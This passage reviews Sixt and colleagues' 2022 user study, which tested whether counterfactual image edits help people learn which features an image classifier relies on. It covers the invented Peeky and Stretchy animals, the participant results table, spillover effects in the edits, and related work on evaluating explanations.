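A person may be able to name a change without learning what the classifier uses. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could learn what a classifier uses, with pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky's legs pointed inwards and Stretchy's outwards. When the legs were in between, colour helped to tell the animals apart, because Stretchy was more often red and Peeky more often blue. The shape of the blocks was also correlated with the class, but only when the legs already identified the animal. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

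Sixt and colleagues had generated the pictures, so they could change one attribute at a time and measure which ones the trained network used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its decisions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Although shape and background flipped similar shares of decisions, the change in background explained less than 1% of the variation in the score change, compared with 31% for shape and 75% for colour. Changing the background sometimes flipped a decision, but it didn't move the score in a consistent direction.

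The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which turns a picture x into features z = φ(x) and can turn them back without loss. Its score is wᵀz + b, and the edited picture is

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This edit follows the whole decision normal, so legs, colour and shape all change together. A second group saw a simple baseline of 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score. A third group saw "concepts", which are sets of pictures with highlighted regions that the network represents similarly.

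In a first study, 43 of 50 participants gave usable answers, and only 49% recognised that colour mattered, which confirmed that the baseline left room for improvement. The main study randomly assigned 240 people with academic degrees to the three groups and taught them the task with videos. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. After exclusions, 192 participants remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

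| Group | Participants | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Baseline | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the baseline was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people recognise the legs and the hidden colour bias as relevant, but made them worse at dismissing the background. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these single-attribute comparisons in advance, although they corrected for the number of tests.

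Spillover misled some participants about the background. A separate network measured how far each attribute moved along the edits, with averages of 0.66 for the legs, 0.44 for colour and 0.045 for the background. Of the 21 participants who wrote that they had noticed the background changing, 12 concluded that it was relevant. The questions also gave participants a list of the five attributes to consider, which real users lack. Without that list, some might have overlooked the colour bias or found biases that were not there.

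There is still little evidence on how well these explanations work for people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of user tests of counterfactuals for images, one of them with 26 participants. In *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 volunteers compared edits from two methods, but the researchers had excluded cases where either method failed to reach the target class with enough confidence. The comparison can show which successful edits people prefer, but not whether they would discover a bias. *DEXTER* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It asked 100 online workers to rate how well written reports reflected the presence or absence of gender bias in classifiers trained with and without it, but the workers judged text and did not have to find the bias in pictures.

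Two findings about heat maps match those of Sixt and colleagues. Bender and colleagues cite research in which people judged a model's decisions no better with heat maps than with the nearest training examples. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which people shown uninformative heat maps predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than people shown no explanation. Researchers should therefore compare any new image-editing method with ordinary examples. Sixt and colleagues estimate that repeating their study with one method and the baseline would cost about £1,400.
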